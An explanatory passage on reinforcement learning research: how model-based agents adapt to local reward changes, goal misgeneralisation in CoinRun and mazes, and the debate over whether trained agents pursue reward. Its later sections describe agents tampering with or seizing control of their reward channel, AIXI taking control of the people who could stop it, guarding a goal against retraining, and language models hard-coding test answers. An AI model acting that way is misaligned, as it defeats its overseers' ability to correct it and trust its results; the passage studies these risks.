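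The two-step planner has a subtler problem. Its model learns what state the agent reaches two steps after an action, and the second step depends on the agent's policy at the time. By the end of phase 1, that policy heads for T1, so the model predicts that a step towards T2 will be followed by a step towards T1, returning the agent to where it began. Phase 2 provides no data from outside the zone to correct this prediction. In the earlier grid experiments by van Seijen and colleagues, a five-step model led to faster learning from scratch than a one-step model, but its LoCA regret was 34,770, compared with 1,680 for the one-step model.

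Both failed planners mostly moved back and forth in phase 2 and usually earned nothing. Sarsa did better than either because it kept walking to T1 and collected the reward of 1. A planner with partly outdated values can therefore fail this test by losing the old behaviour without finding the new one, rather than by continuing the old behaviour out of habit.

MuZero seems to share the problem of outdated values. It trains its value function on search results stored when it visited a state, and it doesn't recompute them when it replays that state. So during phase 2, the training targets for states outside the zone don't change, however accurate the reward model becomes near T1. Wan and colleagues believe this partly explains MuZero's poor result. MuZero also searches when it acts, but a search of 50 simulations can reach at most 50 steps ahead. The Mountain Car task takes 80 to 120 steps, so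 the old values still determine where the car goes.

### PlaNet and DreamerV2 at the Reacher arm

Wan and colleagues then tested two agents that learn from images. DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, trains a policy on imagined rollouts. PlaNet has a similar world model but no policy. At each step, it compares many action sequences in its model and carries out the start of the best one.

The agents controlled a two-jointed arm, and its workspace had two targets in opposite corners. They earned reward for every step that the tip of the arm was on a target, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. One target served as T1 and had a one-way boundary around it. Both agents learned to go to T1 in phase 1, but neither switched to T2 in phase 2.

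Both agents train their world models on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. One version of each agent kept everything in its buffer. The other emptied its buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 runs of random actions, so it had to be told when the task changed. Both versions failed, and maps of DreamerV2's predicted rewards showed why.

With the full buffer, the reward model overestimated the reward at T1 because it learned from old transitions with a reward of 4 as well as new ones with a reward of 1. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamerV2 predicted about 2.5 for T1 after phase 2. A model that predicts the average would give 2.5 if half the samples were old. Since T2 is worth 2, an agent using such a model would prefer T1 until fewer than a third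 of the T1 samples were old. DreamerV2 still went to T1 even after much longer training in phase 3.

With the emptied buffer, the predicted reward at T1 was correct, but the predictions for the rest of the workspace were badly wrong. Neural networks tend to lose old predictions when they train only on new data, because the same weights produce both the old and the new predictions. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to replay old experience, but here that would keep training the network to predict the wrong reward. A smaller buffer holds less outdated data but also loses data that is still correct.

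These two failures concern the model, whereas outdated values are a failure of planning. PlaNet helps to separate the two kinds of failure because it doesn't rely on a value function. In these experiments it could plan 50 steps ahead, and a target was only about 25 actions away on average. Its planning should have been good enough to find T2, so its model's predictions were probably at fault.

Wan and colleagues also built an agent that avoids all four problems, a version of Dyna with a linear model. Each situation uses only a few of the model's weights, so learning about T1 hardly affects the predictions for T2. The agent plans from situations it has visited throughout the environment. On Mountain Car, it came close to the best return soon after the change. When they replaced the linear model with neural networks, the agent no longer adapted well, even with the best settings they could find.

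### Forgetting in the right place

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved the buffer problem by making a full buffer discard the oldest sample near the new one, rather than the oldest sample overall. When the agent revisits T1 and finds a reward of 1, the buffer discards the old transitions with a reward of 4 and keeps those from T2.

The agent needs a way to measure how close two states are. Before the main training, it explores at random and trains a small network to give each state a position in an abstract space. States that are one action apart end up close together, and other states end up further apart. This network then stays fixed.

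With the new buffer, a neural version of Dyna adapted on Mountain Car and in a small grid world presented as images. On Mountain Car, the buffer ended with about 30,000 samples, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted, coming close to the best return in phase 2 of the Reacher task. DreamerV2 did the same when the targets moved between runs. Its predicted reward for T1 fell to about 1, and it kept its prediction for T2.

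In the grid world, whether an agent appeared to adapt could also depend on when it was tested. Agents with very large ordinary buffers came close to the best return for a while in phase 2, when new samples outnumbered the old ones from T1 and the buffer still held enough samples from the rest of the grid. They got worse later, as the buffer lost those samples too.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, changed the model as well as the buffer. Their agent groups states by the rewards it found there, and in these tasks it always formed three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. In the less resource-intensive of two designs, the groups share one network but have separate reward predictors and separate lists of samples. When a classifier detects a reward that doesn't fit what the agent has seen before, the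 agent clears the affected group's list and retrains only that group's reward predictor.

PlaNet, Dreamer and the neural version of Dyna all adapted faster with this method than with local forgetting. The same pattern held in two harder versions of the test, one with noisy rewards and one that also made the ground around T1 slippery after the change. The method needed about as much memory and time as the ordinary agents, while an alternative with three complete models needed three times as much.

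Both repairs worked, but they suit the test unusually well. Random exploration could reach all the relevant states, and the targets were close. Grouping states by reward is also easy with only three clearly different rewards, and it may be much harder in a game where many events give points. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe LoCA as a tool for analysing one ability, not as a benchmark of how good an agent is.

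### What about newer agents?

There appears to be no published LoCA test of DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 or TD-MPC2. Alver and colleagues cite DreamerV3 when they write about "Dreamer", but they took their comparison agents and settings from the DreamerV2 experiments. We therefore can't assume that the conclusion about DreamerV2 applies to these three agents.

Related experiments give some reason to expect similar problems. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated robot walk and then doubled gravity. The ordinary agent, which kept all its old experience in the buffer, remained stuck at an average return of about 256 between 30,000 and 90,000 steps after the change. A version that kept only the most recent 10,000 transitions reached 459. When gravity rose by only half, the ordinary agent recovered to about 900, roughly its original level, while the version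 that discarded data reached only about 716. Whether old data helped or hurt depended on how much of it was still right after the change, the same dilemma as in the Reacher task.

Yang's experiment changed gravity everywhere and kept the reward the same. Unlike a LoCA test, it didn't require the agent to apply a local discovery to places it hadn't revisited. It covered a single task, with three runs from the same starting point.

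Other recent work with DreamerV3 has mostly changed the physics too. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a small car needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to reality and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in its dynamics. It leaves changes to the reward function to future work. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes the reverse of LoCA, in which the dynamics change and the agent updates only its predictions of what follows from an action. Its reward predictor stays frozen and guides the policy without any new reward. This predictor functions much as we would expect a stored goal to, since it stays the same while the agent looks for new ways to score highly on it.

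TD-MPC2 would be an interesting case for a LoCA test because it plans only three steps ahead, so a corrected reward at T1 would have to reach distant states through its value function. Dreamer 4 would need additional training before anyone could test it, because its reward model stays fixed while the policy learns.

### What does a failure say about the agent's goal?

An agent may still go to T1 after the reward has dropped to 1. Whether this shows that the agent has a habit and no goal depends on which part of the agent is out of date.

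An agent with an outdated reward model may still be choosing well by its own predictions. PlaNet is the clearest example, because it has no policy that could store a habit. It searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, so it goes to T1 if the prediction for T1 is too high. Similarly, a person who walks to a shop that closed yesterday still wants to buy something. A failure caused by an outdated reward model is therefore not evidence that the agent lacks a goal.

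However, it leaves open what the goal is. The reward model contains the agent's information about the rewards the environment gives, but it is also the only part of PlaNet that ranks outcomes. We can describe the agent as seeking reward and being wrong about T1, or as still preferring T1 to T2. Both descriptions predict the same arm movements in phase 2. Their predictions differ only if the reward model receives good data. An agent that seeks reward should then switch to T2, as PlaNet did with local forgetting.

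If an agent's model has forgotten the reward at T2, the agent can't compare the two targets, so its choice of T1 is little evidence of what it would prefer if it could compare them. To find out, we would first have to restore the missing predictions.

The best evidence of a habit would be an agent whose policy still takes it to T1 even though its model is right about both targets. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) reports a similar mismatch between model and policy in DreamerV3, although the experiment concerned old skills and not a changed reward. The agent learned four small grid-world tasks in sequence and kept all its experience. In all three runs, its policy became much worse at one of the earlier tasks, even though its reward model could still distinguish success from failure in that task as well as before and its value estimates were still high.

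Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the skill from imagined rollouts alone. DreamerV3's usual policy update failed in all three runs, though in one of them the return rose to 0.84 before falling back to 0.38. A different method, which scored imagined rollouts with the frozen model and trained the policy to copy the best quarter, succeeded in all three. The agent therefore contained the information needed for the right behaviour, but the usual training didn't produce that behaviour. This is a single-author preprint about a small agent, so it is better evidence that this can happen than that it is common.

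DreamerV2 probably failed on the Reacher task for a different reason, an incorrect world model. When local forgetting changed the data used to train that model, the agent adapted, even though the method of training its policy stayed the same. The policy could therefore follow a correct model.

The researchers froze the agents' weights only while they measured performance. For the rest of phase 2, DreamerV2 kept training its policy on imagined rollouts, so a pass shows that the world model and the training process together can redirect the policy. If the reward model were corrected but the policy were not trained further, DreamerV2 would still go to T1, like the background planner in the three-junction maze, whereas PlaNet would change course at its next decision.

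## Which goal does an agent learn when several fit its training?

Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top right corner of every training maze. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then fit the training equally well. If we move the cheese without changing the reward, and the agent skilfully makes its way to the empty corner, this is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct.

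### Following the wrong partner

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an example that nobody had set up on purpose. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that took the correct order, and it learned to follow this partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and did far worse than a random policy. Its past reward was one of its inputs, so it had the information it needed to stop.

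The same agent also showed plain incompetence. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. It lost little reward by getting stuck, whereas it lost more with every wrong sphere when it followed the misleading partner.

A wrong reward is a separate problem from goal misgeneralisation. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces can do well by that reward and still lose the game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when an agent's goal misgeneralises in a new situation, the agent does badly there by its training reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a system can have both problems at once.

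Shah and colleagues set two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little extra training would be enough for it to do the task well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. They don't require the agent to represent this other goal internally.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations, using modified games from the ProcGen collection. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, must get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

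The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of whether it is looking for them, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a policy that moved right with random jumps got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own version of the experiment, the agent earned almost the same reward as before.

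Langosco and colleagues tested three other tasks.

| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze I | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze II | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs |
| Keys and Chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

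Each chest uses up one key, so half the keys in the last test were useless. In Maze II, the training reward doesn't determine which choice is right. Choosing the gem is a mistake if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

All of Langosco and colleagues' agents were model-free. They learned with PPO, which trains a policy using a value function. The agent that followed its partner was also trained to predict the partner's position, but Shah and colleagues don't mention a world model when they describe it.

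### The same coin in a world model

Suppose we train DreamerV3 on CoinRun levels where the coin is always beside the wall at the end. Its reward model learns from real rewards, which the agent receives only where the coin and the wall are together. A reward model that predicts 10 for reaching the coin and one that predicts 10 for reaching the wall make the same predictions on this data, so they have the same loss. The model that predicts whether the episode continues has the same ambiguity, because every successful run ends at both the coin and the wall. The latent state may not distinguish them either. If the two always appear together in training, the encoder could use one code for both, and the model could still reconstruct every training image.

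If the reward model has learned to predict reward for reaching the wall instead of the coin, training on imagined rollouts makes the problem worse. In a new level with the coin halfway along, the model predicts no reward for touching the coin and a reward of 10 for reaching the wall, so the policy gets better at running past the coin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if an agent plans with a biased reward model, getting better at predicting its actions' effects could increase goal misgeneralisation, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Only real experience can correct the reward model, for instance when the agent runs into a coin in a new level and receives a reward that the model didn't predict.

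The reward model may instead be right and the value function wrong. Langosco and colleagues looked for this error in their model-free CoinRun agent by comparing its value estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

In DreamerV3, imagined rollouts could correct such a value function, but slowly. Suppose a rollout starts at the wall of a new level and the policy stays there for all 16 steps. The reward model correctly predicts no reward, but the value function still predicts a return of nearly 10. With the λ-return and DreamerV3's usual settings, the new target is only about 3% below the old estimate, because it is partly computed from the value function's own estimates. The error would shrink over many updates, or faster if some rollouts went back to the coin.

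An agent's policy can also learn something different from its value function. Langosco and colleagues let their agent walk through the end wall. Its value estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, so an agent that followed them would have stopped there. Instead, it went through the wall in all 114 cases. Apparently the policy had learned to move in one direction, even though the value function had learned to favour the place where the coin had been.

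DreamerV3's policy could learn to move right rather than to reach the coin, even if its reward model and value function were correct. Its imagined rollouts start from stored states, and in all of these the coin is at the end of the level, so moving right earns the full imagined return. After training, the policy would probably run past the coin in the first new level where the coin is elsewhere.

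A correct reward model becomes useful once the new levels are in the replay buffer. Imagined rollouts can then start from those levels and train the policy to turn back for the coin, even if the agent has never collected a coin in the middle of a level. A model-free agent would need real rewards to learn this. PlaNet, which has no policy to retrain, could go for the coin straight away if it were within planning range.

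Some evidence suggests that learned reward models pick up misleading cues. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem "reward confusion" and relates it to CoinRun. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that several reward models for simulated robot tasks relied too much on the colour of a cube and became less accurate in new conditions. A method that also learned from the reasons behind people's preferences remained 79% and 90% accurate in two tasks with misleading background colours. This evidence is indirect because these reward models learn from comparisons between behaviours, while DreamerV3's learns from rewards in the environment.

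*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how a similar mistake could arise in MBPO. In its example, an open door brings a reward and also turns on a light. The agent may learn that the light causes the reward, and its policy can fail badly if the light stops working.

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of goal misgeneralisation in model-free and model-based agents. The experiment should be feasible, since DreamerV3 has learned the ProcGen games, which include CoinRun. Researchers could train DreamerV3 on CoinRun with the coin at the end of each level, then move the coin and check the reward model, value function and policy separately.

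### Does training choose the simplest goal?

Armstrong and colleagues state the common conjecture that an AI selects "the simplest goal compatible with the data". They support it by citing work on neural networks in general, not with an experiment of their own. The conjecture fits CoinRun, where moving right seems simpler than finding a coin, but it fits some of the other results less well.

Agents sometimes learn a goal that doesn't fully fit their training data. In one version of Maze I, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, so that "go to the cheese" still fitted every maze but "go to the corner" did not. The agents still relied on the corner until the region was quite large. A preference for simplicity could explain this only if training favoured a simpler goal even when it gave a lower return, or ended before the agents learned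 the goal with the higher return.

Description length also has difficulty explaining the Keys and Chests agent, since "collect keys" is no shorter than "open chests". Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happens more often. They expect agents to favour goals that give frequent feedback or rely on features that suit the network, and neither property is the same as having a short description.

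The experiments also differ on which features agents prefer. In Maze II, agents usually followed colour and ignored shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape generally had more influence than colour. They trained 298 PPO agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then had each agent choose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. The comparison of shape and colour is based on these scores.

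Counting bits would have led us to expect a preference for colour over shape. Naming one of the three goal colours takes about 1.6 bits, while naming one of the four shapes takes 2, and a program that checks a colour can be shorter than one that recognises a cross. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to convolutional networks, the standard type for images. Earlier work found that these networks classify by shape more than colour. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, and their agent preferred colour, so the details of the objects or the training must also matter. The relevant kind of simplicity seems to be how easily a particular network learns a feature, which we can't judge from a description of the feature in words or code.

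Brown and Young tried to predict what their agents would learn from a number for each feature, its salience. In their model, an object's score is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the score of the goal object to a fixed level. If all values start at zero and training on one feature doesn't affect others, feature *i* of the goal object receives this share of the score:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

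Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the salience of the feature, and the sum covers all features of the goal object. Suppose every shape has a salience of 2 and every colour a salience of 1. After training on a red cross, the cross shape accounts for 80% of the score and red for 20%. If the agent then trains on a black cross, the shape already supplies 80% of the score it needs, so only the remaining 20% is divided between the shape and the colour. Black gets a fifth of that, or 4%, compared with 20% if the agent had trained on black crosses from the start.

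In the real agents, too, features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on a second goal, and a shared feature made it harder for new features to gain value. The order of training could therefore change the final preferences, which a rule that picks the simplest goal for a given set of data can't explain. However, a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences.

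The full model uses the same 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it was still good at predicting the choices of agents trained in two stages. They used one algorithm, one type of network and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. The saliences may be quite different in a world model. In DreamerV3, reconstructing images probably gives a large wall more weight than a small coin, but this is a guess that needs testing.

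### Training on levels that distinguish the goals

The simplest remedy is to include situations in training where the goals lead to different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained only with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

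Longer training episodes can have the same effect. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents earned reward for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. When training episodes lasted 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, and the agent later kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes also experienced the time after the monsters were gone, and learned to go back to collecting apples.

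These remedies require the designer to know which situations to add. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use an adversary, a second program that looks for levels where the agent does much worse than it could. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the return it misses out on:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

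*V* is the expected return under the intended reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary training maximises the average return over all levels, while minimax-regret training is meant to minimise the largest regret in any level.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at this policy. Minimax regret scores a policy by its largest loss in any level, so losing 1 in a single level gives the policy the worst possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and the best worst-case regret is 0. A policy within 0.01 of that loses at most 0.01 in any level, however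 often that level occurs after training.

The first argument shows only that ordinary training *can* produce the wrong goal. In experiments with PPO agents in three grid worlds, it often did. When training levels were sampled at random, agents in two of the worlds pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. In the maze with cheese usually in the corner, all the adversarial methods worked when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. The strongest, which could edit levels and calculate the best possible return exactly, worked at every non-zero percentage tested, down to 0.001%.

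Outside such simple environments, the best possible return is usually unknown. A more practical method estimated it as the highest return the agent had achieved in the level. In a version of Keys and Chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in the levels that mattered, so the adversary underestimated the regret there and the level-editing method did worse than random sampling.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention world models as one possible source of training levels, but their method needs a reliable reward in the levels that distinguish the goals, and an imagined level may not provide one. If DreamerV3's reward model has learned to predict reward for reaching the wall instead of the coin, a policy that runs to the wall has no regret in any imagined level, even when the coin is somewhere else, so the adversary would find nothing to correct.

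Other proposals change the world model or the planner. In the video game *Pong*, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) proposes extracting a model of causes and effects, which should still apply if the opponent behaves differently. The method uses the game's internal memory, which a real-world robot doesn't have. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that agents that set their own targets could reduce goal misgeneralisation by rejecting targets they can't reach. That wouldn't help in CoinRun, where the wall is just as reachable as the coin.

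Armstrong and colleagues kept two reward functions that fitted the training data. Their agent explored 50 new CoinRun levels without receiving any reward and used images from those levels to construct one function that favoured the coin and another that favoured the right-hand end. A person could then choose between the functions by looking at a typical image for each. After further training with the coin function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 65.42% when it maximised the average of the two functions. The algorithm is proprietary and the test covered only one game.

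A world-model agent could similarly keep several reward models and ask a person when their predictions differ. This would help only if at least one of them had learned to predict reward for reaching the coin, and networks with the same biases might all learn to predict it for reaching the wall.

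## Does the trained agent pursue its reward?

An agent that runs past the coin to an empty wall gives up reward, so it can't be pursuing reward in that level. Usually the answer is less obvious. Suppose a person trains a robot to put litter in a bin by pressing a button that rewards it each time it does so. A robot that pursues a tidy room and a robot that pursues button presses will both collect litter, and they will behave differently only once they can reach the button.

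### Turner's case against reward-seeking

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for collecting litter, training makes the robot more likely to repeat the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising litter and moving an arm towards it. Training would strengthen a computation about the button only if that computation was already running and had contributed to the action. Turner suggests reading "reward" as "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" implies something the agent must want.

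Turner gives two replies to the objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that seek it. The first is that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly pursue other things. The second is that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, for example, selecting for reward also selects for taking litter to red objects. The evolution example shows only that selecting for something needn't produce agents that pursue it. The second reply is stronger, since agents in the goal misgeneralisation experiments learned to pursue things that had merely accompanied reward.

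Another objection is based on proofs that algorithms such as Q-learning find the policy with the highest return. These proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Turner writes that if people did this, anyone would end up crossing the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. A real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so it may never learn from experience what the button does.

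A capable robot might still work out what the button does. Turner expects it to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press it again, and the robot would later put away less litter. This assumes that the robot already has a goal about litter and can predict the effects of training. Quintin Pope, whose discussions with Turner led to the essay, points out that such a robot might also take control of the button to protect its goal from further training. So an agent could have a reason to interfere with its reward even if it doesn't seek reward.

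Turner still expects capable agents to care about reward a little, as many people do. Training on many unrelated tasks might also strengthen computations about reward, since reward is what those tasks have in common. He has since distinguished pursuing reward from "reward hacking" by language models, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program. A model that does this has found an unintended solution to the task, which doesn't show that it seeks reward for its own sake.

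### Branwen's objection

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, considers Turner's claim either trivial or wrong. For model-free policies, it resembles the familiar point that organisms carry out their evolved adaptations rather than calculate how to maximise their fitness. He thinks the claim is false for model-based agents. An agent that uses tree search works out which actions lead to the most reward and takes them, and he asks in what sense this is not optimising reward.

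Turner agreed that a search which scores outcomes by their reward does optimise reward. In September 2023 he added a note to his essay to say that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which make actions more likely when good returns follow them. He later explained that the note describes what the essay analysed, but that he thinks the essay's lesson applies more widely. He still denies, for example, that AlphaZero optimises its reward.

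An agent that searches exhaustively does pursue its reward. For example, a program can list all four runs through a three-junction maze, add up the rewards on each and take the best run. If someone changes the listed rewards so that a different run is best, the program switches to that run immediately, because its choice doesn't depend on earlier training.

### AlphaZero and the limits of search

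AlphaZero searches only some continuations and uses a neural network's learned values to judge the positions where it stops. Branwen argues that these values don't change what the system optimises. If the search runs long enough, it covers the whole game tree and scores every ending by its true reward, so errors in the learned values no longer affect which move it chooses. He compares the network to a cache, which stores the results of a slow calculation so that a program can look them up. Adding a cache doesn't change which function the program computes.

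Turner would call a model-based agent "reward-driven" if it is effective and most of its optimisation comes from searching directly for reward. AlphaZero plays extremely well without its search, so he attributes most of its skill to the network. The network could favour something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces.

Branwen's claim is about a search with unlimited time, while Turner's is about the searches AlphaZero can run in practice. Suppose we train an AlphaZero-style program on noughts and crosses, then reverse the rules so that three in a row loses, without retraining the network. With five empty squares, the board has at most 325 continuations, counting unfinished ones, so a search of 800 simulations could examine them all and play the reversed game correctly. An empty board has up to about 986,000 continuations, so the search relies mostly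 on the network's old values, and the program can still play for three in a row.

By Turner's criterion, the answer also differs between games. MuZero played Atari games well even when it followed its policy with almost no search, but its play at Go kept improving with longer searches. Search therefore contributes more to its skill at Go than at Atari, although Turner's criterion doesn't include a way to measure that contribution.

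Branwen also cites how search programs play Go. When they are ahead, they give up territory to make the win safer, and when they are behind, they take large risks. This is good evidence that they pursue winning rather than territory. But it can't show that they pursue reward rather than winning, because in ordinary games their reward depends only on who wins.

### Why a Dreamer-style policy is the hard case

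DreamerV3's policy learns from an explicit reward model but acts without searching or consulting that model. Turner's argument seems to apply to this policy too, because its update has the same form as REINFORCE, except that the returns come from imagined rollouts. A reward predicted by a model still strengthens whatever computations led to it, just as an observed reward would. If the litter robot were a Dreamer agent, imagined practice could strengthen its computations about litter without creating any about the button.

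Branwen's cache comparison also applies, since the policy network stores the results of optimising an explicit reward. But a cache gives the right answers only while it is up to date. After the reward changes, DreamerV3's policy is out of date until new imagined rollouts have retrained it. DreamerV3 with its training running therefore looks much more like a reward optimiser than its policy does alone.

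One participant in the debate suggested that people stop talking about what "the RL agent" optimises, because the phrase can refer to either the algorithm or the policy. DreamerV3's algorithm is designed to optimise predicted return, but we can't determine from the loss formula whether its policy pursues reward, some outcome or nothing at all. Another participant distinguished direct optimisation, which searches for a good answer each time, from amortised optimisation, which learns to produce good answers without searching. AlphaZero does both. DreamerV3 uses only amortised optimisation when it acts, unless its policy has learned to do something like a search internally.

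Turner's argument is also somewhat less secure for DreamerV3 than for a plain PPO agent. He assumes that a policy mostly has no computations about reward for training to strengthen. DreamerV3's policy receives the same latent state that the reward model uses to predict reward, so it has information about future reward from the start, though it may not use it. Turner has considered a few model-based designs, and he expects an agent's design to substantially affect which values it develops.

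### PlaNet and a goal that can be located

The question is easier to answer for PlaNet, an early relative of Dreamer that has no policy network. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, uses PlaNet as an example of what it calls internally represented goals. A policy has such goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

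PlaNet searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. If its reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, Ngo and colleagues would count these as goals and say that PlaNet plans towards them.

That condition may not hold, because they say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned. We know which part of the agent ranks outcomes, but that part is a neural network that takes latent states as input, and nobody can simply read what it favours. It might favour a tidy room, the sight of a full bin or a pressed button. Researchers could test this by giving PlaNet's reward model two imagined states that never occurred separately in training and seeing which one it ranks higher. The same test on DreamerV3 would show what the training rewards, but not what the finished policy pursues.

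Ngo and colleagues also apply their definition to model-free policies, because a single network might represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights and activations without separate parts for them. They regard it as an open question how often this happens.

### Byrnes: the value function is what motivates

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI systems that would work like the human brain, describes an agent with a world model, a planner, a value function and a reward function. The planner proposes courses of action and the value function judges them. The reward function occasionally corrects the value function after the fact, as if someone outside the agent were editing its preferences, but it doesn't choose anything itself.

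For example, a man might put on his shoes to go and buy sweets. At first, the thought of eating the sweets motivates him, so his value function is anticipating a later reward. After many such trips, putting on the shoes may feel worthwhile by itself, because his brain has stored the expectation that something good will follow. The value function can also assign values to ideas that a designer never listed in the reward, such as trying to differentiate both sides of an equation.

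Byrnes originally described the problem as a possible mismatch between the value function and the reward function. Another researcher objected that the two should differ. If a child gets a reward for being high up, the top of a slide gives a high reward but has a low value, because the child is about to slide down. The value function is right if the Bellman update, using the reward function and the world model, leaves it unchanged. Byrnes accepted the correction and restated the problem as a mismatch between the value function and the expected sum of rewards.

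Under the corrected standard, a better value function can lead an agent to tamper with its reward. If the litter robot could press its own button all day, a value function that correctly predicted its rewards would give this plan a very high value. A value function based only on litter would make worse predictions, but the robot would leave the button alone. Byrnes thinks that the kind of agent he describes has no automatic incentive to tamper, because it judges plans by its present value function. It tampers only if that function has come to favour tampering. He compares this with people, only some of whom are hedonists.

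The two also disagreed about whether such an agent must keep learning after its release. Byrnes thought it must, because an agent that picks up a new idea in conversation also has to learn when the idea is worth using. The other researcher thought that broad training before release and some form of memory might be enough. If Byrnes is right, the reward function keeps changing the agent's preferences after release, so the motivations the agent had at the end of training may not last.

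### AIXI and the incentive to tamper

Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI maximises its reward. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and updates the weights as evidence arrives. It picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that it resembles any agent that real training produces.

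Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain why AIXI would interfere with how its reward is given. If a program can simulate the world, one of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so AIXI will probably come to give it the most weight as evidence accumulates. If a course of action would then give AIXI lasting control of the key, and of the people who might take that control away, AIXI would find it and carry it out.

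*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) extends the argument to other advanced agents that learn about their goal from observations. Cohen and Hutter give a simple version in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation). A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

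All past rewards fit two hypotheses: that reward follows the box, and that reward follows whatever the camera sees. Bayes' rule shows what the past data *D* can say about them:

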